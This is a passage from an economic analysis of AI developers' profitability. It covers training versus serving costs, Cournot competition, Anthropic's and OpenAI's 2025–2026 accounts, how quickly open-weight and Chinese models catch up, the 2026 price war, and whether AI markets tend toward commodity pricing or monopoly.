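Amodei's second example describes an industry where this growth has ended. A developer spends $100 billion a year on compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run models. It uses half of the compute to serve customers, which brings in $150 billion a year, and the other half to train new models. Its annual profit is $50 billion after paying for training.

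Whether it makes a profit depends on two numbers, the gross margin (m) and the share of compute that goes to training (t):

profit = compute × (m − t) / (1 − m)

In the example, the developer makes a profit because its gross margin (m) is 67% and the share of its compute that goes into training (t) is only 50%. With the same gross margin, a developer that put 70% of its compute into training would lose $10 billion a year.

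Amodei expects developers to stop well short of that point because training has diminishing returns. Raising spending from $50 billion to $70 billion buys only 1.4 times as much training, and he thinks the extra $20 billion might do more good if spent on serving customers or on better engineers. Patel replied that a developer would gain a lot from extra compute if its competitor was buying it. This is the business-stealing effect, which can make extra training profitable even when it improves the model only slightly. Amodei also expects competition to push research budgets up.

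### Whether training is a running cost

Patel's objection has four steps:

1. A developer can charge more than its running costs only while its model is better than the alternatives. In his words, "your margin is limited by how good the alternative is."
2. Rivals catch up quickly. A developer that stopped training would earn profits for perhaps two months.
3. To keep its margin, it therefore has to keep training new models.
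4. The cost of the next model is then part of the cost of earning today's margin, and leaving it out makes the business look better than it is.

Amodei agrees that a developer has to keep training new models, because a company that served only its current ones would fall behind and lose its customers. He disagrees about how much this will cost in the long run. He said that compute was growing about threefold a year and that the economy can't grow nearly that fast, so spending on each new model must eventually level off while the methods keep improving.

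His estimates suggest that the limit is near. He put the industry's compute in 2029 at perhaps 300 gigawatts, costing at least $10 billion a year per gigawatt, or $3 trillion in total. Four more years of tripling would take that to $243 trillion, more than the world now produces in a year. But even after the cost stops growing, it can still be large enough to absorb all the profit.

Patel and Amodei disagree more deeply about what limits the margin. Patel thinks it is the quality of the next-best model, so developers can earn money only as long as they keep making fast progress. Amodei thinks a few firms can keep positive margins even when none is far ahead. He compares AI to cloud computing, where three or four companies sell fairly similar services and still make money because a newcomer would need enormous capital and great skill to enter the market. He also argues that AI models differ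 from one another more than cloud services do.

The high cost of entry helps Amodei's case less than it might seem to, because much of it is the cost of training a competitive model, which firms already in the market also have to keep paying. Patel wants to count this same spending against profit. Amodei also conceded that his argument could fail if AI models become able to build other AI models, because the skill needed to enter the industry could then spread to everyone.

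### Cournot competition

Amodei cited an 1838 model by the French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot to support the claim that a few firms can keep positive margins. In the model, each firm chooses how much to sell, taking its rivals' sales as given, and the price settles at the level where customers will buy the total amount offered.

Suppose customers will pay $40 per million tokens, minus $1 for every trillion tokens the industry sells in a month. Running a model costs $4 per million tokens. With three identical firms, each sells nine trillion tokens at a price of $13 and earns $81 million a month before training costs. If one firm sold ten trillion while the others still sold nine trillion each, the price would fall to $12 and that firm would earn $80 million. If it sold eight trillion instead, the price would rise to $14 and it would again earn $80 million. So no firm can earn more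 by changing its sales while the others keep theirs the same.

| Number of firms | Price per million tokens | Gross margin | Each firm's monthly earnings before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $22.00 | 82% | $324 million |
| 2 | $16.00 | 75% | $144 million |
| 3 | $13.00 | 69% | $81 million |
| 4 | $11.20 | 64% | $52 million |
| 11 | $7.00 | 43% | $9 million |

Margins shrink as firms enter but don't fall to zero. If each firm must also spend $60 million a month on training, three firms make $21 million each after that cost. A fourth would reduce each firm's monthly profit before training to $52 million, which is less than training costs, so the fourth firm stays out. This is the industry that Amodei has in mind.

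But suppose each of the three firms raises its training budget to $81 million to outdo the others, and none wins any customers from its rivals. Their gross margin is still 69%, but their profit is zero. Cournot's model supports Amodei's point about margins but doesn't settle Patel's question about profit, because it takes the cost of staying in the market as given.

Another French mathematician, Joseph Bertrand, objected in 1883 that firms set prices, not quantities. Two firms with identical products would then undercut each other until the price reached $4. David Kreps and José Scheinkman showed in 1983 that Cournot's result can return if firms first commit to a limited capacity and then compete on price. AI developers buy their compute well in advance, which makes Cournot's assumption reasonable as long as compute is scarce. If they have bought too much, each has a reason to cut prices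 to put its idle chips to use.

### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic filed a prospectus in October 2026, before selling shares to the public. A week later, it added its third-quarter results in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The figures below come from three summaries of the two filings: Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026), Sacra's *Anthropic*, and Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026). Some of the first-quarter figures were calculated by subtraction from figures in these summaries.

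| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | $3.4 billion | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | $1.40 | $2.08 | $1.72 |
| Operating result | −$1.7 billion | +$1.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | about −12% | 19% | 15% |

The adjusted margin leaves out share-based pay and certain charitable charges, including $2.0 billion in the third quarter for matching employees' donations. The donations have little to do with the business of selling AI, but share-based pay is a real cost, because staff who did not receive shares would expect more cash. Headlines about far larger losses refer to the net loss of $104 billion over nine months. Sacra attributes $94 billion of that to changes in the value of convertible notes and similar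 instruments, which used no cash.

In the interview, Patel pointed out that the three leading developers were not making a profit and asked what would change. Anthropic's second quarter was its first with an operating profit (Williams 2026, *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*). Revenue more than doubled in three months, while spending on compute rose by about two-thirds. Amodei had predicted this pattern, arguing that a developer makes a profit when it has underestimated demand and so bought less compute than it could have used.

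In his steady-state example, a developer brings in $1.50 for each dollar it spends on compute and is very profitable. Anthropic brought in more than that per dollar of compute in the third quarter and still reported an operating loss. The example treats compute as the only cost, whereas Anthropic spent about $7.7 billion on other things that quarter, including the donations.

Anthropic's accounts also give some support to the idea that models earn back what they cost to develop. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports sales of $16.3 billion and a cost of revenue of $2.4 billion for the first half of 2026, which left $13.9 billion. For 2025, Reuters reported revenue of nearly $4.6 billion and an operating loss of more than $8 billion, figures repeated in *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026). Anthropic's total costs in 2025 were therefore around $13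 billion, including most of the development of the models it sold in early 2026. The $13.9 billion left from six months of sales was enough to cover those costs. This is only a rough test, because Anthropic doesn't publish accounts for each model.

Some evidence also supports Patel's objection. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old. Of the $8.9 billion that Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of the year, at least $6.5 billion (73%) went to uses other than serving paying customers, compared with 50% in Amodei's example. The company came close to breaking even only because its gross margin was very high.

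Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes this partly to its models getting worse in practice relative to rivals' models. He also mentions claims that demand is seasonally weak in those months. If he is right about quality, revenue depends on staying ahead, as Patel argued. But sales still grew by almost half in three months, so customers did not abandon Anthropic when its models fell slightly behind.

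### OpenAI's accounts

The journalist Ed Zitron made OpenAI's audited results for 2025 public, and the Financial Times verified them, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of about $34 billion, or $2.60 for every dollar of revenue, which left an operating loss of $20.92 billion.

Anthropic did slightly worse that year, spending about $2.75 per dollar of revenue, according to figures from Reuters. In the first half of 2026 it spent $1.04. A loss like OpenAI's is therefore consistent with Amodei's account of a company in the middle of a rapid expansion, but it is equally consistent with Patel's view that the expansion is a permanent cost of doing business. One year's accounts aren't enough to show which view is right.

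### Why a gross margin is not a rent

Anthropic's cost of revenue in the first half of 2026 implies a gross margin of 85% (Palazzolo, *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*). This margin overstates any monopoly profit because it leaves out the cost of training. How much that matters depends on how long each model sells.

Take Amodei's model again, with its $4 billion of revenue and $1 billion of running costs spread evenly over a year. Compare it with an identical model that a rival overtakes after four months, ending its sales:

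| | Sells for 4 months | Sells for 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.33 billion | $4 billion |
| Inference | $0.33 billion | $1 billion |
| Gross profit | $1 billion | $3 billion |
| Gross margin | 75% | 75% |
| Training | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Left over | $0 | $2 billion |

Both columns have the same gross margin, yet one model earns $2 billion and the other earns nothing. If the profit lasted only the two months Patel suggested, the developer would lose half a billion dollars.

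Even the $2 billion is not all economic rent, because the developer must also pay its researchers, give its investors a normal return and cover training runs that produced nothing worth selling. If only one training run in three led to a successful model, each success would cost $3 billion including the failures, and the gross profit from 12 months of sales would only just cover that. In the growth models described earlier, firms keep entering until profits only just cover costs, including those of failures, on average.

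Azhar's figure suggests that models sell in large volumes for closer to six months than twelve. At six months, the model in the example would earn $500 million. But a developer often replaces its own model with a better one and keeps the customers who switch. A single training run can also support more than one product. For example, Sacra reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 use the same underlying model with different safeguards. Both make the profit on a single model hard to define, so it is safer to judge a developer by its total spending over several years.

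### Buying capacity before demand is known

A data centre takes a year or two to build, so a developer has to decide how much compute to buy long before it knows what customers will want. Amodei's steady-state example shows what a mistake costs. The developer has already bought $100 billion of compute, and whatever customers don't use goes to research:

| Compute that customers use | Revenue | Compute left for research | Profit |
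|---|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | $90 billion | $70 billion | −$10 billion |
| $50 billion | $150 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| $70 billion | $210 billion | $30 billion | $110 billion |

When demand is weak, the developer makes a loss but can train a stronger model. When demand is strong, it earns more than twice the planned profit but has less compute for the research that would keep it ahead, so its next model may be weaker.

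Small errors in forecasting growth become large when revenue is multiplying. Anthropic began 2026 with annualised revenue of about $10 billion, after growing roughly tenfold a year. Two more years at that pace would bring it to $1 trillion, but fivefold annual growth would bring it to only $250 billion. Amodei said a company that had bought $1 trillion of compute a year would go bankrupt even with revenue of $800 billion. He therefore bought less compute than the most optimistic forecast would justify.

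Buying too little compute is also costly. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's annualised revenue reached $80 billion by the end of October 2026, close to the tenfold pace that Amodei had been unwilling to bet on. In the third quarter, the company used $5.0 billion of compute under short-term contracts, which it said cost "significantly more" than compute under its multi-year contracts. If that short-term compute had been 12% cheaper, Anthropic would have had no operating loss.

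Anthropic has responded by committing to spending further in advance. Its purchase commitments and leases now total about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. According to Sacra, about $447.5 billion of this is due before 2031, including $69.8 billion in the 12 months after September 2026. That first year's payments are about four times the third quarter's revenue. If the rest of the pre-2031 spending were spread evenly, Anthropic would pay about $116 billion a year. It would then need annual revenue of $200 billion to keep earning $1.72 per dollar of compute. Williams also concludes that revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

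Kahn reports that many of Anthropic's customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. Customers had contracted for only $13.8 billion of future revenue at the end of September. By contrast, Tully found that 70% of the $630 billion in infrastructure contracts he examined could not be cancelled.

Anthropic depends less on a few buyers than it used to. Two customers each provided 12% of its revenue in 2025, according to the Reuters report. In the first nine months of 2026 no customer provided more than 10%, although the top five together still provided about a quarter. Anthropic also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and its November share sale raised another $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). These funds would get it through a few quarters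 of weak demand, but not years of it.

### How much goes to chip and cloud suppliers

A large part of what customers pay for AI goes to the companies that supply the compute. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent 58% of its revenue on compute and infrastructure. In 2025, OpenAI's costs were $34 billion, and close to half of that went to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors. These payments to Microsoft exceeded OpenAI's revenue for the year.

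Only part of this money is rent, because suppliers have to build data centres and buy equipment. Tully puts chips and other gear at around 80% of a data centre's cost, so much of the money passes through the cloud company to the chip maker.

Scarcity increases that rent. In Amodei's first example, the developer spends $2 billion on compute over the model's life ($1 billion each for training and inference) and keeps $2 billion. If competition for a limited supply raises the price of compute by half, the developer keeps only $1 billion and the chip owners gain the other $1 billion without having improved anything. If the price doubles, the developer keeps nothing. The chip owners are then like the landowner in Schumpeter's cotton example. The high price of Anthropic's short-term compute suggests something like this was happening in 2026, though new data centres should bring the price down in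 time.

Several suppliers also compete with the developers they supply. Google sells Anthropic cloud services and access to its chips, owns part of the company, and develops Gemini. Anthropic has committed at least $121.3 billion to Google's cloud. SpaceXAI, another rival, rents computing capacity to Anthropic. In October 2026 SpaceX reported its first profit as a public company, which Parekh (2026), in *AI*, attributes to its AI business. A supplier that also develops models earns money when a rival it supplies is ahead, so it loses less by falling behind than a developer that only sells models.

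Anthropic is trying to keep more of the money it earns by buying chips and installing them in data centres that others operate. It expects this to cost less than short-term rental, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. But if demand falls, a company that bought its chips has already paid for them, whereas it could have ended a monthly rental.

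## How fast rivals catch up in AI, and what that does to prices

Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. That is much shorter than the one to three years that most American research managers in the 1983 survey thought rivals would need to match a major unpatented product. If a leader's profit ended as soon as an open-weight model caught up, a four-month lead that earned profit at a rate of $4 billion a year would be worth about $1.3 billion at an interest rate of 10%.

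Other estimates of the lag run from about one month to more than a year, because researchers compare different developers and test different skills.

### How researchers measure the gap

Most estimates of a follower's lag look back from its score to the date when the leader first scored as high. The blogger scaling01 (2026) did this in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* for Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI announced on 16 July 2026. Its score fell between those of two OpenAI models from 5 February and 5 March, so it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind.

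A forward-looking gap is the time a follower will need to reach the leader's present level, so it has to be forecast. For example, scaling01 extended recent trends and estimated that the leading Chinese developers would match Mythos Preview roughly 7 to 12 months after Anthropic launched it in April 2026. This gap tends to be longer when the leader has just made a large jump.

The choice of tests matters at least as much. The figures above use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). Epoch uses the results to work out how hard each benchmark is, so models that took different tests can share one scale. The testing firm Artificial Analysis sets the weights by hand, with 58% going to coding problems and tasks for AI agents. Kimi K3 was strong at these, but on a test of advanced mathematics it scored below an OpenAI model that was seven months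 old.

Estimates of the lag differ in a similar way for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) puts it 3.4 months behind on Artificial Analysis's index. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran its own tests and found it about level with a model from six months earlier (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026).

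| Model | Gap on Artificial Analysis's index | Gap on another measure |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 3.4 months | About 6 months (CAISI) |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 1.2 to 1.6 months | 4.4 to 5.3 months (Epoch's index) |

The gap is also wider in some fields. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind the frontier in cyber skills, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. In August, Britain's AI Security Institute had estimated four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

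### Whether the lag is getting shorter

Epoch's estimate rose slightly, from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. But *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, concluded that the time to catch up has halved with each era of AI models. Open-weight models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. They later took 4.8 months to match Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and six to match OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

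These findings are compatible because Cloutier and colleagues measured how long it took to match the first important closed model of each era, while Epoch tracks the distance to the best closed model at the time. By the time an open-weight model matches Opus 4.5, Anthropic and OpenAI have released several better models. Together, the two companies released a model every 51 days on average in the latest era, compared with every 120 days in the previous era. Three eras are also weak evidence for a trend.

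### How often first place changes

The best-known public ranking is LMArena, where visitors compare two anonymous answers to the same request and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings using Elo, a system from chess in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning.

First place on the LMArena leaderboard changed 21 times in 39 months, according to an article on the Chinese site ifeng (心怡, 2026, *资本开支越大，领先窗口越短*). The average stay at the top was therefore less than two months, and the longest, by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, was five months. 心怡 seems to have counted changes of model rather than developer, so the total would include cases where a developer replaced its own leading model and kept the lead.

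Stanford University's AI Index 2026 found that the top four developers (Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI) were within 25 points of one another. With a 25-point gap, voters would prefer the higher-rated model only about 54% of the time.

Leads are even shorter on Epoch AI's index. According to Epoch's list of record-holders, Gemini 2.5 Pro held the record for 16 days in 2025 before OpenAI's o3 beat it. In Epoch's May 2026 scores, the lead passed from Google to OpenAI, back to Google and back to OpenAI between November 2025 and March 2026. Each new leader was ahead by about one point or less, while the margin of error for a single model spans about ten points. Meta was further behind. Its Muse Spark, released in April 2026, reached a level that Anthropic and OpenAI had passed two months earlier.

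### The gap between American and Chinese developers

Epoch AI found that the American lead has averaged seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. In its April tests, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, about eight months behind. DeepSeek had presented the model as roughly equal to much newer American ones, according to The Decoder. In June, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, estimated the lead at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

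The lead looks much smaller in percentages. Fortune (2026), citing the AI Index, reported that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 39 LMArena points, or 2.7%, in March 2026. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence estimated the gap at 6% in June, down from 9% in May. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3% by October.

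A percentage of an Elo rating means very little, because the scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating wouldn't change any prediction about who wins, but it would shrink the 2.7% lead to 1.6%. The 39-point lead means that voters would choose the American model about 56% of the time, but it doesn't measure how long the Chinese developer will need to catch up.

The gap may also widen again. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that American export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation could increase it to nine months.

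### Why a gap on a benchmark differs from a gap in use

Developers can train on problems that closely resemble a public test, which raises a model's score more than its general ability. CAISI therefore also uses PortBench, a private software test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language.

| Model | Public test (SWE-Bench Verified) | Private test (PortBench) |
|---|---|---|
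| GLM-5.2 | 75% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87% | 61% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 78% |
| Mythos Preview | 90% | 80% |

GLM-5.2 was six points behind GPT-5.5 on the public test and 36 behind on the private one. Training for the public test may explain part of the difference, but it may not explain all of it. The two tests involve different kinds of work, and the two American models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, also rank in the opposite order on the private test.

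A higher benchmark score doesn't guarantee a more useful product. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it scored no better on Epoch's index than OpenAI's GPT-5 from August. Yet Cloutier and colleagues write that most experts regard it as the start of the era of AI agents because it was so reliable. In their own tests, Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5, but their firm still preferred Fable for daily work. They credit this partly to Anthropic's software around the model, such as its coding tool Claude Code.

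Public comparisons also leave out models that developers have not released to the public. scaling01 notes that Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, while the public got the comparable Fable 5 only in June. A rival that matched the best public model in May would still have been months behind what Anthropic could use in its own research.

### How rivals catch up

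The cheapest way to catch up is to read what others publish. Google described the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in a 2017 paper, and many developers still explain their methods in technical reports. Even a partial description helps. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that a small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. But leaders also read their followers' papers, so published methods speed up everyone.

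Researchers who change jobs take knowledge with them, including methods their former employer never published. This knowledge moves to the leading developers as well as away from them, and the richest developers can pay researchers the most. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the lower cost of living in China.

Chip makers and cloud companies sell to many developers, so rivals can buy or rent the same chips if they have the money and, for Chinese companies, if export controls allow it. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. Developers use more of their compute for experiments than for final training runs, so having less money limits how many ideas a rival can test as well as how large a model it can train.

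Distillation lets a follower skip some of this work by training its model on a stronger model's answers. Epoch AI estimates that this might cut the compute needed several-fold, though the evidence is patchy. Distillation also takes little data, since about four billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 model. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude.

Smaller distilled models lose more of the original's ability. On a mathematics contest, R1 scored 80%, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 73%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 29%. Distillation also can't fully replace training by trial and error, so a follower still has to train its model that way too. How much of Chinese developers' progress comes from distillation is disputed. 心怡 reports that Anthropic accused Moonshot of distilling Claude to build Kimi K3, and that Moonshot denied it and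 credited its own design.

Open weights make catching up even easier than distillation does, since a newcomer can start from a finished model and adapt it. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted in Willison (2025), wrote that many Chinese companies needed only six months to reach roughly the level of the best open-weight models. Some had begun work on such models only after DeepSeek's success.

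Matching a rival's AI capabilities costs less than reaching them first, because a follower knows that the goal is possible and roughly which approach works. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several developers produced their own within months, sometimes with several times less compute. Epoch compares this to the four-minute mile, which more runners managed after the first had done it.

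The cost of training a model of a given quality also falls as methods improve. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites an estimate by Epoch's researchers that this cost halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost about $710 million four months later, a saving of less than a third, and $125 million after two years.

A follower saves much more if it settles for a slightly worse model. Suppose a model's error rate falls by 5% each time its developer doubles the compute. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would make only about 19% more errors than the leader, while the leader would need more than 10,000 times as much compute to halve its own errors. Under these conditions, many developers can afford to stay close behind the few that can afford to lead.

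Epoch AI reaches a similar conclusion. It thinks distillation is the only one of these channels that clearly helps poorer developers more than rich ones, and that it probably doesn't help enough to make up for a tenfold difference in compute.

### The price of the best model and the price of a fixed capability

The price of a given level of ability has fallen very fast. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, rivalled OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost, according to Epoch AI. Epoch also found that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card match the best models within a year.

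The price of the best model has not followed the same path. These are the input prices of OpenAI's main flagship model, leaving out its more expensive "Pro" versions:

| Date | Model | Price per million input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3 | $10.00 |
| June 2025 | o3, after a price cut | $2.00 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | $1.25 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 |

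Goldstein and Salib cite the fall in price from $10 for o3 to $1.25 for GPT-5, the better model, as evidence of fierce competition. They date the start of the fall to January 2025, but o3 only went on general sale in April, so the eightfold drop took less than four months. Most of the drop came from one price cut. 心怡 reports that OpenAI reduced o3's price by 80% in June, after Gemini 2.5 Pro had come close to o3's performance at a quarter of the price.

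By September 2026 a new OpenAI flagship again cost $10. Customers got far more for the money than with o3, but OpenAI was able to charge more than it had for GPT-5. The higher price may partly reflect a larger model that costs more to run, so we can't tell from the price how much of the $10 was rent.

### The price war of 2026

Open-weight models put pressure on prices through the summer of 2026. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June and Moonshot announced Kimi K3 a month later. By early August, falling token prices were pushing AI companies to cut their costs, according to *AI companies are now racing to the bottom* (Martindale, 2026). In September DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash, a cheap model that, according to the company, beat its previous flagship on several benchmarks.

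On 21 September xAI released Grok 4.7 and advertised it as good value. It lost most of that advantage within 24 hours, according to *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier* (Mills, 2026), because Anthropic and OpenAI released cheaper models the next day. Anthropic said Claude Opus 5.5 performed as well as its flagship Fable 5.1 and cost around 40% less to run than Opus 5, released in July. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna cost half as much as the model line they replaced, which was already discounted.

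Both companies said they were passing on savings from greater efficiency. In *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026), Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, said the price war was reducing the companies' ability to profit from AI. Both claims could be true, since competition can force a company to make price cuts that greater efficiency lets it afford. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin fell in the third quarter of 2026, but the September cuts came only eight days before the quarter ended, so its accounts don't yet show whether the cuts are reducing its profitability.

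Some customers moved, and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash rose to first place on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives access to many developers' models, after its usage jumped 172% in a week. OpenRouter is a poor guide to the whole market, though, because most people who use Claude don't go through it. Cloutier and colleagues reported a broader sign in August. Fireworks, a company that runs open-weight models for customers, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what customers had bought through OpenAI's developer service in late March. Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Heating Up* (2026) reported that by October, OpenAI was taking business from Anthropic as both prepared to sell shares to the public.

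Lower prices can still raise a developer's profit if sales grow enough. Suppose a developer charges $20 per million tokens, pays $4 to run the model and cuts its price by 40%, to $12. Its margin falls from $16 to $8, so it has to sell twice as many tokens to earn the same amount. If its running cost also falls by 40%, the new margin is $9.60 and sales need to rise by only 67%. Mills reports that analysts at Citadel Securities found usage was growing fast enough for total spending on AI to rise. But that total covers the whole industry, and part of it went to chip makers and cloud companies.

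### Developers that raised their prices

China had an earlier price war, and prices there later went up. In May 2024 DeepSeek cut its price to about a hundredth of what OpenAI charged for GPT-4 Turbo. Within about two weeks, ByteDance advertised a price 99.3% below the industry's usual level, Alibaba cut its prices by 97%, and Baidu made its main models free, according to 心怡.

The large companies could make up their losses by selling cloud services, but start-ups couldn't. Some start-ups paid more to run a model than the large companies charged for using one. In January 2025 one start-up, 01.AI, stopped training very large models. By August 2025 more than 70% of the 17 developers in a Chinese survey were raising prices, and DeepSeek had raised its output price by 50%.

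The increases continued in 2026. Z.ai charged 67% to 100% more for GLM-5 in February, and in July DeepSeek announced that it would double its flagship model's prices at peak hours. Moonshot priced Kimi K3 at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, the same as the standard price of Anthropic's mid-range Claude Sonnet.

These increases have several explanations. Weaker rivals had left the market, and models such as GLM-5 and Kimi K3 were better than their predecessors, so customers would pay more. Computing capacity was also short. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than supply. DeepSeek's peak pricing looks like a response to this kind of shortage, since it charges more only when its chips are busiest.

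### Whether models have become commodities

A commodity is a product, such as crude oil, that buyers treat as the same whoever sells it. 心怡 argues that AI models are becoming commodities because developers have few secrets, hold no patents that keep rivals out, and use the same suppliers. On this view, an AI developer can't charge ten times as much for a slightly better model, just as an oil company can't charge ten times as much for crude that is 3% purer.

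List prices don't support the strong form of this claim. In December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra cost twice as much per token as Google's Gemini 4 Argon and about 2.7 times Kimi K3's launch price. Across a wider range of models, Chinese ones cost up to 17 times less than American equivalents, according to an American think tank's report summarised in 虎嗅网's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). If buyers saw these models as interchangeable, the expensive ones would hardly sell, yet Anthropic's revenue kept growing through the third quarter of 2026.

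The true premium may be smaller than these ratios. scaling01 notes that Kimi K3 needs more tokens than American models to reach an answer. If it needed twice as many tokens as Fable for a given job, Fable would cost only a third more.

A better model is only part of the reason for the premium. 心怡 attributes much of Anthropic's success to switching costs, which arise because companies have built its models into their daily work. If so, a developer could keep charging more for a while after rivals matched its model. The September price cuts suggest that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was willing to rely on this.

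The commodity argument is stronger for older levels of ability. Once several open-weight models can do a task, customers can choose among them, and companies such as Fireworks can compete on price to run the same model. A developer can charge a large premium only for work that these models can't yet do well. That work changes as open-weight models improve, so the premium can last for years even though developers can't charge it for any single model for long.

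### Fast following and natural monopoly

Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, and Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, make a similar point in their 2026 essay in the *Minnesota Law Review*. They are answering the legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, who see signs in AI of a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two. Railways are the usual example, because a second track between the same towns costs as much as the first.

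Training an AI model is expensive and running it is cheap, which resembles laying track and running trains. Goldstein and Salib give three main reasons why the comparison fails:

- Training costs are small compared with sales. They put the cost of training GPT-5 at perhaps $1 billion, while OpenAI expected revenue of more than $13 billion in 2025.
- Followers can enter cheaply. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which outperformed GPT-4, for just over $5 million, compared with over $100 million for GPT-4. If the cost of laying track had halved every eight months, they argue, a second railway could soon have competed with the first.
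- Customers don't all want the same thing. Some prefer Claude for code and ChatGPT for mathematics, so one firm is unlikely to satisfy everyone.

A developer can charge monopoly prices only briefly, and only for tasks that open-weight models can't do. In one scenario, each of four leading developers has $10 trillion in annual revenue by 2045 but keeps only 1% of it as profit, because rivals at the frontier and just behind it hold prices down.

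The cost comparison is weaker than it looks, because a developer that wants to stay at the frontier pays for much more than one training run. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent around 40% of its revenue on compute that it did not use to serve paying customers. DeepSeek's $5 million figure also excludes the cost of the research that led to V3. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure excludes such costs too, and that anyone can now build on DeepSeek's published work.

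Their argument is more convincing about the market just behind the frontier than about the frontier itself, where they count only about four firms. They don't regard this as a failure, because large temporary profits at the frontier would reward innovation, and followers would take those profits away quickly enough to make the leaders innovate again.

That depends on followers continuing to release models that others can use. Epoch AI observed in April 2026 that Alibaba was leaning towards closed releases, and that Meta was backing away from open models, which it had once championed. Baidu moved towards open releases after DeepSeek's success. Governments could also restrict open-weight models, as OpenAI and Anthropic have urged American policymakers to consider. If fewer developers released their weights, a leader would still face rivals with similar models, but its customers would have fewer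 cheap alternatives.

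## What could make an AI lead last

Schumpeter expected competitors to end every innovator's extra profit, and in AI they have usually needed only months to catch up. But a lead could become permanent if being ahead made it easier to get further ahead. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, warn that this process, which economists call tipping, may happen in AI as it did with digital platforms such as social networks. In those markets, many firms followed a first mover. After years of losses, most of them gave up, and the one or few survivors earned monopoly profits.

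The two economists attribute tipping among platforms to economies of scale and scope, network effects, data collected from users, and users' reluctance to switch. They think network effects are weak in AI, because one ChatGPT user gains little when another joins. The other forces apply, and AI adds a new one because a developer with a better model can use it to build the next model faster.

The AI market can change quickly. A draft paper from September 2023 described OpenAI's GPT-4 as far ahead of its rivals. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that beat the original GPT-4.

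### The rising cost of training

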